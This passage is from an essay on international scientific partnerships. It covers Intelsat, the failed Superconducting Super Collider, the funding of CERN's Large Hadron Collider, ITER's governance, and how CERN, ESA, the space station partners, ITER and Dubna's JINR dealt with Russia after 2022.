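American officials had political reasons for resisting regional systems. One memorandum in the National Archives argued that the United States could not grant Canadian and European requests for separate satellites without endangering Intelsat. It also expressed concern that relaxing the policy would help the Soviet Union find members for Intersputnik, a rival it set up in 1971. But the policy gave Europeans another reason to want their own launcher, which they later got with Ariane.

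Intelsat began to compete with domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, including Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Middle East. Many of the countries behind these systems also belonged to Intelsat, and they had little reason to withdraw, because a member's ownership share and payments fell automatically when it used Intelsat less. If a country with 6 per cent of the traffic moved half of it to a regional satellite, its share would fall to about 3 per cent, but it would keep its seat in the assembly and could still use Intelsat for calls to the rest of the world. Membership kept growing, from the 19 countries listed in 1964 to well over a hundred in the 1980s.

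### The United States lets in competitors

Intelsat's charge for a telephone circuit fell from $64,000 a year in 1965 to about $10,000 by the early 1980s. Pelton, who worked for Intelsat by then, says customers saw little of the saving. The national telephone monopolies that owned Intelsat bought its circuits cheaply and kept their own prices high. Large users, especially banks, campaigned for competition.

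PanAmSat, Orion and three other American companies asked the US telecommunications regulator for permission to launch international satellites. The Reagan administration decided to support private systems for business customers while leaving public telephone traffic to Intelsat. Pelton points out this limit was easy to evade because a company's internal telephone exchange could pass ordinary calls through its private satellite link.

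Intelsat found it hard to respond because it had to charge every member the same rate for the same service. Suppose, with invented figures, that half its circuits were on busy routes and cost $6,000 a year each to provide, while the other half were on remote routes and cost $14,000. A charge of $10,000 per circuit would cover its costs. If a rival offered busy circuits for $8,000, Intelsat could match that price on every route, but it would lose $6,000 on each remote circuit and make only $2,000 on each busy one. If it kept its price, it would lose the customers on the busy routes and run a loss of $4,000 on each remote circuit. This is the problem of the core again, since the users of the busy routes could do better on their own.

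Fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. Forethought argues that rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat partly because competition had forced down its prices everywhere, including in poorer countries where it could otherwise have charged more. The United States wanted any reform to increase competition, but many members were monopolies at home and comfortable with the existing arrangement, as Gleason, an American telecommunications official, complained in 1997. Intelsat was privatised in 2001. It bought its longtime competitor PanAmSat in 2006, later went bankrupt because of its debts, and became part of its Luxembourg rival SES in July 2025.

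### Was it a success?

Forethought considers early Intelsat a success. Its satellites served the whole world within five years, and it held a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade and far outcompeted Intersputnik. The United States got the system it wanted, while its allies gained technology and a growing share of control.

American control of the technology explains the members' early unity better than loyalty to the idea of a single system does. Canada and European governments were already asking for separate satellites before the 1971 agreement, and American officials were using their control of launches to discourage them. However, Intelsat kept operating as an intergovernmental body for 28 years after Comsat lost its majority and for more than 20 after Ariane's first flight, and many countries still found it useful when they had other choices.

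The loss of the American technical lead also cannot explain why the private challengers of the 1980s were American. The United States still had some of the world's strongest satellite manufacturers, but it no longer wanted a single system. Forethought links this change to the end of the Cold War, but the Reagan administration had backed private competitors several years earlier. The administration's belief in domestic competition, at a time when a court had ordered the break-up of AT&T, seems a better explanation.

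## Why did the Superconducting Super Collider find no partners when ITER did?

Intelsat's first members joined a satellite system that the United States had designed, because they had no other way to get one. The United States tried much the same approach with the Superconducting Super Collider. It designed the accelerator as a national project, awarded it to Texas and then asked other countries for $1.7 billion. By September 1992 they had committed about $15 million in goods and labour. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion.

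ITER's founders designed their fusion reactor together and chose the site later. The United States still left in the late 1990s, though it returned in 2003 with a smaller share. The bigger difference between the projects was probably that European governments already had CERN, while no ITER member had a comparable reactor. Japan was the only other country that could have paid a large part of the collider's cost, and it would not commit until Congress did.

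### From a world accelerator to an American one

Physicists had originally hoped that countries would build a giant accelerator together. *The Mirage of the World Accelerator for World Peace* (Kolb and Hoddeson, 1992) describes almost thirty years of talks among American, European, Soviet and Asian physicists about a shared machine. By the late 1970s an international committee was holding workshops on the machine's design. In July 1983 an American advisory panel surprised the committee's foreign members by recommending that the United States build a very similar machine itself, for less than $2 billion.

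CERN had just discovered two important particles, the W and the Z, and American physicists wanted to regain the lead. This rivalry influenced the size of the new machine. In 1984 European physicists settled on a future collider with an energy of about 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts), which would fit in a 27-kilometre tunnel that CERN was about to build. Riordan (2016), a historian of the project, argues that a 20 TeV American collider would have been too close in energy to the European one, and that Congress could have asked why Americans did not join CERN's project instead. The Americans chose 40 TeV and a ring of 87 kilometres, and kept to both in 1990 even though the design needed roughly $2 billion more.

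The Department of Energy then held a contest for the site, and 25 states entered. One proposal put the ring across the border between New York and Canada, with Canada supplying cheap electricity. According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), the department excluded the proposal because foreign help would give it an unfair advantage over sites within a single state. The department later hoped for $50 million from Canada but had not opened negotiations by November 1992.

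Two days after George Bush, an adopted Texan, was elected president, the energy secretary announced that Texas had won the competition to host the collider. Mervis, in *Big Collisions Are In Store For The SSC*, quotes one reaction: "We need to reestablish the primacy of the United States in science". That was a poor argument for attracting foreign partners. Riordan and his colleagues estimate that building in Texas, instead of beside the existing Fermilab laboratory in Illinois, added about $2 billion to the cost.

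### Who was supposed to pay?

The public estimates rose as follows. They use different price bases, and the first two leave out some items that the later ones include.

| Date | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Spring 1983 | $2.7 billion |
| January 1987 | $4.4 billion |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion |
| 1993 | about $11 billion |

The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Urged to Fully Fund Super Collider* reported in the summer of 1991 that the department had a higher internal estimate, which had already reached $11.8 billion the previous autumn.

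As the cost rose, Congress began insisting on foreign money. In 1990 the House of Representatives passed a bill capping federal spending at $5 billion and requiring other countries to pay 20 per cent of the total. The department's 1991 plan counted on $875 million from Texas and $1.7 billion from abroad. *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, is the best account of what the department got from abroad. The table combines GAO's figures with the department's targets for Japan, Canada and Korea, which AIP published.

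| Country | Hoped for or under discussion | Agreed by September 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $1,355m | none |
| Russia | $63m | $9.3m |
| Canada | $50m | none |
| India | $50m | $1.0m |
| China | $36m | $4.5m |
| Korea | $32m | none |

Even the small sums in the last column included savings on components the department bought. It paid a Chinese laboratory $3.2 million for a component that it estimated would cost $7.7 million in the United States, and recorded the $4.5 million difference as China's contribution.

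The talks with Korea show what potential partners wanted and could not get. Korea offered 240 person-years of scientific and technical work, worth about $30 million, so that its engineers could learn from the project. The US Department of Energy wanted Korea to donate magnets worth $40–50 million instead. Korean firms were willing to donate a prototype if they could bid for the production contract, but the department refused to promise even that.

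### Japan waits for Congress

Japan was supposed to provide about 80 per cent of the foreign money. Its officials told GAO that they were studying the scientific case, the cost and whether the collider could become an international project instead of an American one. They also wanted strong support from the president and Congress before deciding, but members of Congress wanted to see foreign money before supporting the collider. In 1991 a leading Senate supporter warned that the collider would be much harder to defend the following year without "firm foreign commitments", the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

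Japan's caution was reasonable. If it had pledged $1.3 billion and Congress had then cancelled the project, it would have got nothing for the money it had spent. It also had political and economic troubles at home. Yet the White House never pressed as hard as it could have. In March 1993 President Clinton's staff considered a letter asking the Japanese prime minister for $1 billion, but Clinton did not send it. The National Security Council had objected strongly, in a memorandum that Riordan found, because the letter might suggest that the collider mattered more than Japanese aid to Russia.

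The department eventually told Congress that it was confident of only $400 million from abroad, according to GAO.

### Congress cancels the collider

By the time the project ended, the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million, and contractors had dug about a quarter of the tunnel. GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) estimated that closing it down would cost another $568 million, not counting the $539 million refund Texas was demanding.

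Foreign money would not have solved the collider's financial problem, although Senator Bennett Johnston, its main supporter in Congress, believed it might have saved the project. If other countries had paid the full $1.7 billion sought from them and Texas its $875 million, the federal government would still have owed about $8.4 billion of an $11 billion total, far above the House's limit of $5 billion. After January 1991, the cost estimate rose by more than the entire foreign target.

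Partners might still have helped the collider politically, as they may have helped the space station that June. But according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), the station also survived because it supported far more jobs than the collider, in more parts of the country. *Looking Back* also lists the budget deficit, poor accounting and a large group of new members elected to cut spending as reasons for the collider's defeat. Of the 113 new members who took part in the key House vote, 81 voted against the collider.

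### How CERN got non-members to pay

CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994. Its members would not raise their contributions, so the Council planned to install the magnets in two stages and finish in 2008. If non-member countries helped pay, CERN could build the collider in one stage and finish sooner.

CERN could offer non-member countries a place in its new collider's experiments. Non-members normally paid for their own scientists and detectors but not for the accelerator. Almost 500 American physicists were already involved in the new collider's experiments, according to *U.S. Experience in International Collaboration*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 study. The CERN Council argued that countries using the machine this heavily should help build it. Japan promised money in 1995, and India, Russia and Canada followed. In December 1996 the Council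 approved construction in a single stage.

The United States signed its agreement a year later. It promised a fixed $531 million, with $200 million for the accelerator and the rest for detectors, so it did not have to share in overruns. The estimated cost of the collider later rose from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs, and CERN's members had to cover most of the increase.

CERN's request was much easier to accept than the American one. Its members had already committed, so a partner did not have to fear a cancellation vote every year. CERN could also proceed without any particular non-member, though more slowly, whereas the Super Collider's budget had a gap that only Japan could fill.

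### ITER starts as an equal partnership

ITER grew out of a meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan shared the cost of a first design equally. For the detailed design, which began in 1992, each promised staff and equipment worth $300 million over six years. They worked at joint sites in Germany, Japan and California. Each could use the finished design in its own programme, and none had promised to build the reactor.

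This arrangement let governments learn what the reactor would cost before committing, but it also made leaving easy. In the mid-1990s the expected construction cost was at least $6.9 billion. An equal quarter share, spread over seven years, would have cost the United States about $250 million a year. Its entire budget for this type of fusion was $362 million in 1995, and Congress cut it by about a third for 1996, so ITER would have taken roughly all that was left.

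Some American physicists also doubted that the reactor would work as planned, while others wanted to stay in the project. *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that it would be "tragic" for the United States to miss an opportunity it had done so much to create. Congress told the Department of Energy to stop taking part, and by 1999 the United States had left.

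After the United States left ITER, Europe, Japan and Russia paid for a redesign of the reactor that cut its cost by about half. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would return. It expected to pay about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the $5 billion cost, compared with $1.7 billion for a quarter of the first design. The other members did not punish the United States for leaving, probably because they wanted its money and its support in choosing a site.

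### France or Japan?

By the end of 2003, ITER's members had to choose between Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. China and Russia supported the French site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one. Europe and Japan both wanted to host the project, even though the host would pay the larger share of the cost. Neither gave way for eighteen months, and Europe threatened to start building without Japan.

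The negotiators made progress by agreeing on what the loser would receive before they decided who had lost. In June 2005 Japan accepted Cadarache on these terms:

- Europe would pass work worth up to a tenth of the project to Japanese industry, on top of Japan's own share.
- Japan would provide about a fifth of the staff, and Europe would support a Japanese candidate as the first director-general.
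- Europe and Japan would jointly fund other fusion research facilities in Japan, with Europe paying about €340 million.

These side payments gave Japan many of the benefits of hosting at a much lower cost. They also made the project more expensive for Europe, which had agreed to pay half of construction. When India joined in December 2005, the members adjusted the shares so that Europe would pay about 45.5 per cent and each of the other six members about 9.1 per cent.

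### Leaving ITER

Article 26 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) allows "any Party other than the Host Party" to give notice of withdrawal after ten years and leave at the end of the following financial year. The ten years ended in October 2017. In 2006 the governments expected construction to take about that long, so the rule should have kept every member in until the reactor was ready. Because ITER is so late, members can now leave while it is still under construction.

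A member that leaves ITER saves mainly future running costs, of which the United States and Japan each owe 13 per cent. Under the ITER agreement, withdrawal "shall not affect the withdrawing Party's contribution to the construction cost", and a member that leaves once the reactor is operating must also pay its agreed share of decommissioning.

Europe, as ITER's host, cannot withdraw. It can get out early only if every member agrees to end the project. This protects the other members, who are sending equipment to a site they do not control, but it also commits Europe to stay however much the cost rises.

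The Agreement is weaker on enforcement. Members must try to settle disputes by consultation and mediation, and can go to arbitration only if both sides agree. If a member left and stopped delivering parts, the others could not take it to court without its consent.

### Paying with parts

Most contributions to ITER are in kind, and a member receives credit for the agreed value of each part, whatever it spends. Suppose a part valued at 100 costs 160. The member making it pays the entire extra 60. If the members shared that amount in proportion to their contributions, Europe would pay about 27 and each of the others between 5 and 6.

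This protects each member from the others' overruns and gives it a reason to control its own costs. It also means that nobody knows exactly what ITER costs. In 2018 an American official put the total at $65 billion, while ITER's managers said about $22 billion.

The same system slows decisions. A design change that improves the reactor may raise one member's costs, so that member has a reason to resist it. The director-general cannot reassign work without the consent of the members concerned. Changes to the total budget or the cost shares need a unanimous vote. In 2015 the members created a reserve fund to pay for late design changes, which removed one cause of these disputes.

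The problems combined in the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion fuel. Europe was to make seven of the vessel's nine sections and Korea two, but Europe fell behind and the members moved two of its sections to Korea. When the first Korean sections reached France, their edges did not match closely enough to weld, and engineers had to repair them. Europe delivered its last section only in October 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026).

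### Missed payments and a later start

The United States soon had trouble paying its share again. For 2008 the administration asked Congress for $160 million for ITER and got less than $11 million. In the 2010s Senate committees repeatedly proposed ending American funding, although the Agreement did not yet allow any member to leave. The United States fell behind on its cash contributions but remained a member and kept building parts. Russia did the same after 2022, despite European sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) explains.

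Europe faced a larger crisis because it had a larger share of the project. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that Europe's part of construction would cost €7.2 billion, up from €2.7 billion when Europe joined. European governments capped spending at €6.6 billion up to 2020, but still had to find an extra €1.3 billion for 2012 and 2013. They took most of it from unspent money elsewhere in the EU budget. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that by October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's cost at €25.8 billion. This was €4.2 billion more than before, and the auditors doubted whether the EU could pay.

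In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a new schedule and asked for about €5 billion more. Experiments would start in 2034, nine years later than previously planned, and the reactor would first use its full fuel mixture in 2039. Assembly has gone well since then. The sixth of nine large modules went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and engineers installed the seventh in late November. The last two are expected by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

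The new schedule does not fit the Agreement, which expires in October 2042 and sets aside its last five years for shutting the reactor down. Shutdown would therefore begin in 2037, two years before the reactor is due to use its full fuel. The members can extend the Agreement by up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously by October 2036, so any member could demand something in return for its vote.

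### Did the partners need to be there from the start?

The usual lesson drawn from the Super Collider is that partners must join before the design and site are fixed. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended that future projects be "truly collaborative from the outset", and Riordan thinks the collider should have been a world laboratory from the first day. Japan's interest in making the collider an international project supports this view.

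The Large Hadron Collider does not fit this view, because CERN had chosen the tunnel and the basic design long before Japan or the United States agreed to pay. Both countries still joined because they wanted to use what would be the most powerful collider in the world, and after 1993 there was no American alternative. ITER does not fit either, since the United States helped to design it from the beginning and left anyway. Joining early may give a government more of what it wants from a project, but it does not guarantee that the government will pay.

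Budget politics better explains both American decisions, since in each case the cost was growing while Congress was trying to cut spending. Budget politics also helps explain Japan's refusal, but not Europe's.

According to GAO, Western European countries stayed away because they had committed most of their physics money to CERN. *Europe Balks At Support For Collider* (Lloyd) reported that European scientists told Congress, while Reagan was still president, that they doubted there would be any collaboration. The end of the Cold War therefore cannot explain Europe's absence, but it made things worse by removing one of the reasons for spending so much on physics. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) gives particular attention to how the end of the Cold War affected American budgets and science policy.

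An invitation in 1988 or 1991 would therefore have come too late for Europe, even with a site in a neutral country and a shared design. The best time to ask was probably before 1984, when Europe had not yet settled on its own large collider and an international committee was still planning a joint one.

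## What happens when a member becomes a political adversary?

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave its partners a political reason to break with it, whereas Japan had stayed out of the Super Collider and the United States had left ITER largely because of money. CERN let its agreements with Russia expire in 2024, and ESA ended a joint mission to Mars. But ITER kept Russia as a full member, and Russians and Americans went on living together aboard the International Space Station.

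The partners were most willing to break with Russia where the work could continue without it or wait until they had replaced what it supplied. The legal rules mattered most at ITER, whose members cannot expel one another.

Russia hosted the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna and paid more than 80 per cent of its costs. Four members have left since Russia invaded Ukraine, but the institute has carried on with Russian money.

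### CERN lets its agreements lapse

Russia had observer status at CERN, which it received for helping to build the Large Hadron Collider, according to CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus*. The CERN Council suspended that status on 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began. Scientists from Russian institutes could continue working on existing experiments because their access depended on a separate cooperation agreement.

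CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ran for five-year terms and renewed automatically unless one side gave written notice at least six months before it expired. In June 2022 the CERN Council (2022) declared that it intended to end the agreement at the next opportunity, but without formal notice Russia would have stayed until 2029.

The Council took the final decision on 15 December 2023, after postponing the vote once in October. This was its last regular meeting before the deadline for giving notice to Belarus, whose similar agreement was due to expire the following June. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reports that 17 of the 23 members voted in a secret ballot to end the cooperation, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The decision needed a two-thirds majority. If that meant two-thirds of all members,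 it required 16 votes, and two more abstentions would have defeated the proposal. CERN (2023) announced that cooperation would end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia.

CERN could easily replace Russia's funding. Russia had been paying about 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, or 4.5 per cent of the running costs of the collider's experiments. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Russia had also promised 40 million francs for the collider's upgrade, and that CERN would cover the shortfall and expected no delay. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) gives 50 million, apparently because it includes upgrades to the experiments as well as the accelerator. Even the higher figure is about 4 per cent of what CERN's members pay in a year.

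The scientists were harder to replace. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the invasion, including several hundred from Dubna. In August 2023 CERN's management told the Council that 55 of the Russian and Belarusian scientists still involved were critical to running the collider. Because the Council let the agreement run to its end, CERN and the experiments had almost a year after the vote to find replacements and learn what the departing scientists knew.

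The CERN Council cut ties with Russian institutes but let individual Russians stay if they had an employer elsewhere. About 90 scientists found one in Europe or the United States, according to Physics Today. CERN gave priority to people it needed and to those who could not safely go home, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

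Many physicists opposed the decision. Science4Peace, a group of scientists formed after the invasion, asked whether countries would still invest in international projects if they risked exclusion later. This worry is reasonable for CERN, which wants non-members to help pay for its next collider. However, CERN had suspended cooperation only once before, with Yugoslavia in 1992 after a United Nations resolution, so most governments probably have little to fear. Gerson Sher, who spent decades organising American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, supported the break and expected relations to resume when the war ended.

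### ESA gives up a rover that was almost ready

ESA and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, had planned to launch the Rosalind Franklin rover to Mars in September 2022. Russia was supplying the rocket, the landing platform and the small radioactive heaters that would keep the rover warm. ESA suspended the launch in March and formally ended the cooperation in July. Dmitry Rogozin, who then ran Roscosmos, responded by telling the cosmonauts on the space station to stop working with a European robotic arm.

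ESA depended on Russia much more for this mission than CERN did for its collider, since the rover could not reach Mars without the Russian equipment. But the rover was still on the ground, and engineers could store it. ESA needed a new lander and a new rocket, and in 2024 it signed a €522 million contract for the lander and for preparing the rover again. Christa's *When Does Scientific Neutrality Give Way to Political Responsibility?* gives the new launch date as 2028, six years late.

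Russia also withdrew from a project voluntarily. Two days after the invasion, Roscosmos began pulling its staff out of the European launch site in French Guiana, where Russian Soyuz rockets had launched European satellites. ESA moved its Euclid space telescope to an American rocket, which launched it in July 2023. ESA could buy launches on the open market, so it could replace the Soyuz far more quickly than the lander.

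### A station that neither side could run alone

Russia supplies most of the propulsion on the space station. Engines on Russian modules and cargo ships raise the station as it slowly loses height, steer it away from debris and help control which way it points. Without them, the station would eventually fall. The American side supplies the gyroscopes that normally keep the station steady and most of the electricity, which the Russian modules need to work normally.

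Article 28 of the 1998 International Space Station agreement lets any partner withdraw on one year's written notice, without paying a fee or getting anyone's consent. The partners are supposed to try to agree on the terms of withdrawal before the year ends. The rule is stricter for Canada, which must hand over the drawings, software and spare parts that the United States would need to keep using the Canadian robotic arm. Russia has no equivalent duty, although the station needs Russia's engines at least as much as it needs the arm.

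Russia threatened to leave but never gave notice. In February 2022 Rogozin asked publicly who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall if the United States blocked cooperation. That July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia had decided to leave after 2024. Yet eleven days earlier NASA and Roscosmos had agreed to carry each other's crew members, and in 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028.

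Russia's threat to leave the International Space Station (ISS) was weak because it had nowhere else to send its cosmonauts, as its planned national station was still years from launch. Meanwhile, NASA was reducing its dependence on Russia. An American cargo ship raised the ISS's orbit in June 2022, and two years later NASA hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that would bring the ISS down safely at the end of its life. These measures made a sudden Russian exit less dangerous but did not replace everything the Russian modules do.

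In July 2026 Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, announced that the two sides had extended the partnership again and would run the station together through 2030, two years longer than he had said the previous summer. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) also reports a joint plan to wind down flights in late 2030, and notes that air leaks on the station had strained relations. The two sides signed no documents, according to the Russian television channel Звезда's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026), so the new date may be easier to abandon than a formal commitment.

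NASA and Roscosmos extended their crew exchange in November, Lenta.ru reported. Under the exchange, at least one American and one Russian should be aboard the International Space Station even if one country's spacecraft are grounded, so that each country's segment has someone trained to run it.

### Why ITER kept Russia

The ITER agreement has no article on expelling a member. Russia's partners could add one only by amending the agreement, which would require Russia's consent. They could have refused Russian parts or staff anyway, but would then have had to find replacements for equipment designed to fit a half-built reactor.

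Russia kept delivering parts, including one of the reactor's six ring-shaped magnets, about nine metres across, which left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022 and reached the site the following February. Russia is also responsible for some of the devices that heat the fuel with microwaves. Its 9 per cent share of construction would be worth roughly $2 billion, based on the managers' 2018 estimate. Russia had already delivered part of that share, so replacing Russia would have cost less, but the delay could have been serious.

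If Russia had left, it would still have owed its share of the construction cost and would have lost access to a reactor it had helped pay for. It has shown no sign of wanting to leave. In July 2026 its science minister led a delegation to the site in France (JINR, *What's New?*, 2026).

### Law, dependence or cost?

| Project | Russia's legal position | What the others needed from Russia | Outcome |
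|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Observer, with an agreement either side could end | Specialist staff and about 50 million francs for upgrades | Cooperation ended in November 2024 |
| Mars rover | Partner in a joint mission | Rocket, lander and heaters | Cooperation ended in July 2022, launch now due in 2028 |
| Space station | Full partner, free to leave on a year's notice | Engines and fuel | Joint operation planned through 2030 |
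| ITER | Full member, with no procedure for expulsion | A magnet, heating equipment and other parts | Membership continues |

All four outcomes are consistent with Russia's legal status, since it remained in the two projects where it was a full member and lost its place in the two where it had a looser agreement. But the law limited the partners' options without dictating their choice. ESA could have given notice to leave the space station when it ended the Mars mission, but did not. CERN could have ended its agreement with Dubna under much the same rules as its agreement with Russia, but decided to keep the Dubna agreement.

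ESA ended its cooperation with Russia on the Mars rover even though it needed Russia for nearly every stage of the journey. Physical dependence better explains why cooperation on the space station continued, because a station with people aboard needs fuel and supplies every few months, while a rover can wait in storage for six years.

The cost of replacement explains why CERN could act so firmly, since Russia's money was a small part of its budget. It explains less about ESA's decision on the rover, where ESA accepted hundreds of millions of euros in costs and a long delay. ESA may have had little choice, because sanctions and the breakdown in relations had made a Russian launch that September impractical.

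The politics of the other members also mattered. European states control the CERN Council, and most of them wanted to punish Russia. ITER has seven members, including China and India. Even if it had allowed expulsion by a two-thirds majority, as CERN does for a member that fails to meet its obligations, Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea would have supplied only four of the five votes needed. China or India would have had to join them, which seems unlikely. Russia's friendlier relations with China and India therefore probably protected it more than the lack of an expulsion clause did.

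### How Dubna lost its founders

Eleven socialist states founded JINR in March 1956, two years after CERN. The founding agreement fixed what each would pay.

| Founder | Share in 1956 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 47.25% | Russia took over its membership |
| China | 20% | Left in the 1960s, now a partner country |
| East Germany | 6.75% | Ceased to exist in 1990, Germany is an associate |
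| Poland | 6.75% | Left after the 2022 invasion |
| Czechoslovakia | 5.75% | Czech Republic left, Slovakia suspended |
| Romania | 5.75% | Member |
| Hungary | 4% | Gave up full membership, now an associate |
| Bulgaria | 3.6% | Member |
| Albania, Mongolia and North Korea | 0.05% each | Albania left, Mongolia is a member, North Korea is suspended |

China was the first member to become a political adversary of the host. It left in the mid-1960s after falling out with Moscow. Its departure removed a fifth of the income, based on the original scale of contributions, far more than any later departure did.

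The end of the Cold War removed two more paying members. East Germany became part of a united Germany, which chose a looser agreement with the institute, and Hungary later chose one too. On the 1956 scale the two together paid 10.75 per cent, though their shares had changed by the time they left. Hungary's change is striking because a Hungarian, Dezső Kiss, had just served as director, the only non-Russian physicist to have held the post.

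Dubna had also lost one of its main attractions. Until 1990, many East European scientists could take part in research at CERN only through Dubna, according to CERN's *JINR (Observer status suspended)*. Poland joined CERN in 1991, and Hungary and Czechoslovakia soon followed. However, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia belonged to both organisations for the next thirty years, so direct access to CERN did not by itself make them leave Dubna.

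After the Soviet Union broke up, several of its former republics joined the institute in their own right, but they added little money and some struggled to pay. The Tashkent Times reports that the institute suspended Uzbekistan's full participation in 2015 because of unpaid dues. The institute restored the country's membership from 2021, after Uzbekistan had paid more than 60 per cent of the debt and agreed to pay the rest over 20 years.

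### Who left after 2022

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) had 19 members, including Ukraine, when Russia invaded that country in February 2022. At an emergency meeting in March, the members' representatives adopted a statement on the need to preserve the institute's unity. In May, according to JINR (2022), they discussed changing the terms on which some European members took part and said that politics should be kept out of fundamental science.

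The Czech government and parliament approved a complete withdrawal from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, Russia. Radio Prague International's *Czech-Russian nuclear research terminated after over 60 years* reports that the country was suspending its fees and had asked all 25 of its experts at Dubna to leave. On 2 September 2022, Ukraine's government decided to withdraw. Ukrinform's *Ukraine withdraws from JINR headquartered in Russia* (2022) says that Ukrainian scientists had condemned the institute's representatives for being passive about the war. Poland also left, and Moldova followed later.

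Slovakia suspended its membership instead of leaving. Research Professional News reports that it told the institute in May 2022 that it was freezing its research activities. The suspension became formal in 2023. Krzysztof Rusek, a Polish physicist who had served on the institute's scientific council, warned that a country that left would find it "very hard to join again". That gave a government that thought the war might be short a good reason to suspend its membership rather than leave.

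*Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) lists 15 members of the institute as of March 2026, including Slovakia and North Korea, both suspended. Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, strongly criticises the institute, but her membership figures agree with its own earlier list once Moldova is removed. Bulgaria and Romania, which belong to the European Union and NATO, are still members. According to the institute's research plans, the two countries' governments may limit cooperation with it.

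The departures removed only a small part of the institute's income. *Czech Republic withdraws from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz, 2022) reports that Russia already paid more than 80 per cent of the institute's costs in 2022. If the other 18 members had split the remaining 20 per cent equally, each would have paid about 1.1 per cent, and four departures would have removed 4.4 per cent. Poland, the Czech Republic and Ukraine presumably paid more than the average because their economies were larger than most of the others, but the total loss must still have been well below a fifth.

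The institute's budget did fall by more than that. The members approved $293 million for 2022, and Hryn'ova puts the 2023 budget at close to $200 million, though the two figures may not cover the same things. If Russia paid 80 per cent of the 2022 budget, the other members together paid about $59 million, so even losing all of them would not explain a fall of more than $90 million.

The institute's international character suffered more than its finances. Russians make up 93 per cent of its staff, and of the eleven founders only Russia, Bulgaria, Mongolia and Romania are still active full members. No group of members could now outspend the host or take the work elsewhere.

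### New partners, mostly outside Europe

Egypt became a full member in November 2021, shortly before the invasion. Since then the institute has sought partners mainly in Asia, Latin America and Africa. China, India and Brazil have become "partner countries", a status below full membership. Germany, Hungary, Italy, Serbia and South Africa are associates.

China's return is the most important change, given how much it once paid. A committee that coordinates China's work with the institute held its fourth meeting in Wuhan in August 2026, and a Chinese laboratory signed a new agreement on neutron research in September. Vietnam opened the institute's first information centre in South-East Asia the same month. These agreements provide research partners, but the institute has not announced any Chinese contribution on the scale of the original 20 per cent.

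Russia has promised to keep paying. At a meeting in March 2026, its deputy science minister said the country was meeting all its obligations under the institute's plan for 2024 to 2030 and would provide "comprehensive support". JINR (2026) also records that the members set up a working group to revise the institute's charter. They were due to meet again in Mongolia on 6 and 7 November.

### CERN makes an exception for Dubna

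CERN treated the institute more gently than it treated Russia. It suspended the institute's observer status in March 2022, but in June 2024 the Council decided not to end their cooperation agreement, which was due to expire in January 2025 and now runs until January 2030. CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records the decision without giving reasons or a vote.

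The exception covers only existing work by scientists who were already involved, and JINR cannot start new joint projects with CERN. Gianotti, CERN's director-general at the time, wrote that the restrictions of March 2022 would stay in place. In November 2025, Hryn'ova counted 244 people from JINR, including family members, who still had access to CERN's sites. According to JINR, its scientific council said in September 2024 that it "appreciated" CERN's decision.

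The main argument for the exception is that the institute belongs to its member states, not to Russia alone. The CERN Council recognised this in a June 2022 resolution, but also noted that Russia provided most of the institute's money and had close ties to it. Hannes Jung, a German physicist who helped to found Science4Peace, saw the agreement as a way to stay in contact with scientists in Russia.

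Hryn'ova thinks the institute's international status is largely a façade. She found that at least 80 of its 212 Russian partner organisations were under sanctions from one or more governments, and that it had worked with missile and drone manufacturers in Dubna on training and computing. Ukraine sanctioned the institute itself in August 2025. Her evidence of close local ties is strong, though it is harder to show that the work at CERN has helped Russia build weapons. But CERN's exception for the institute clearly weakens its break with Russia, because it lets some scientists based in Russia continue under the institute's name.

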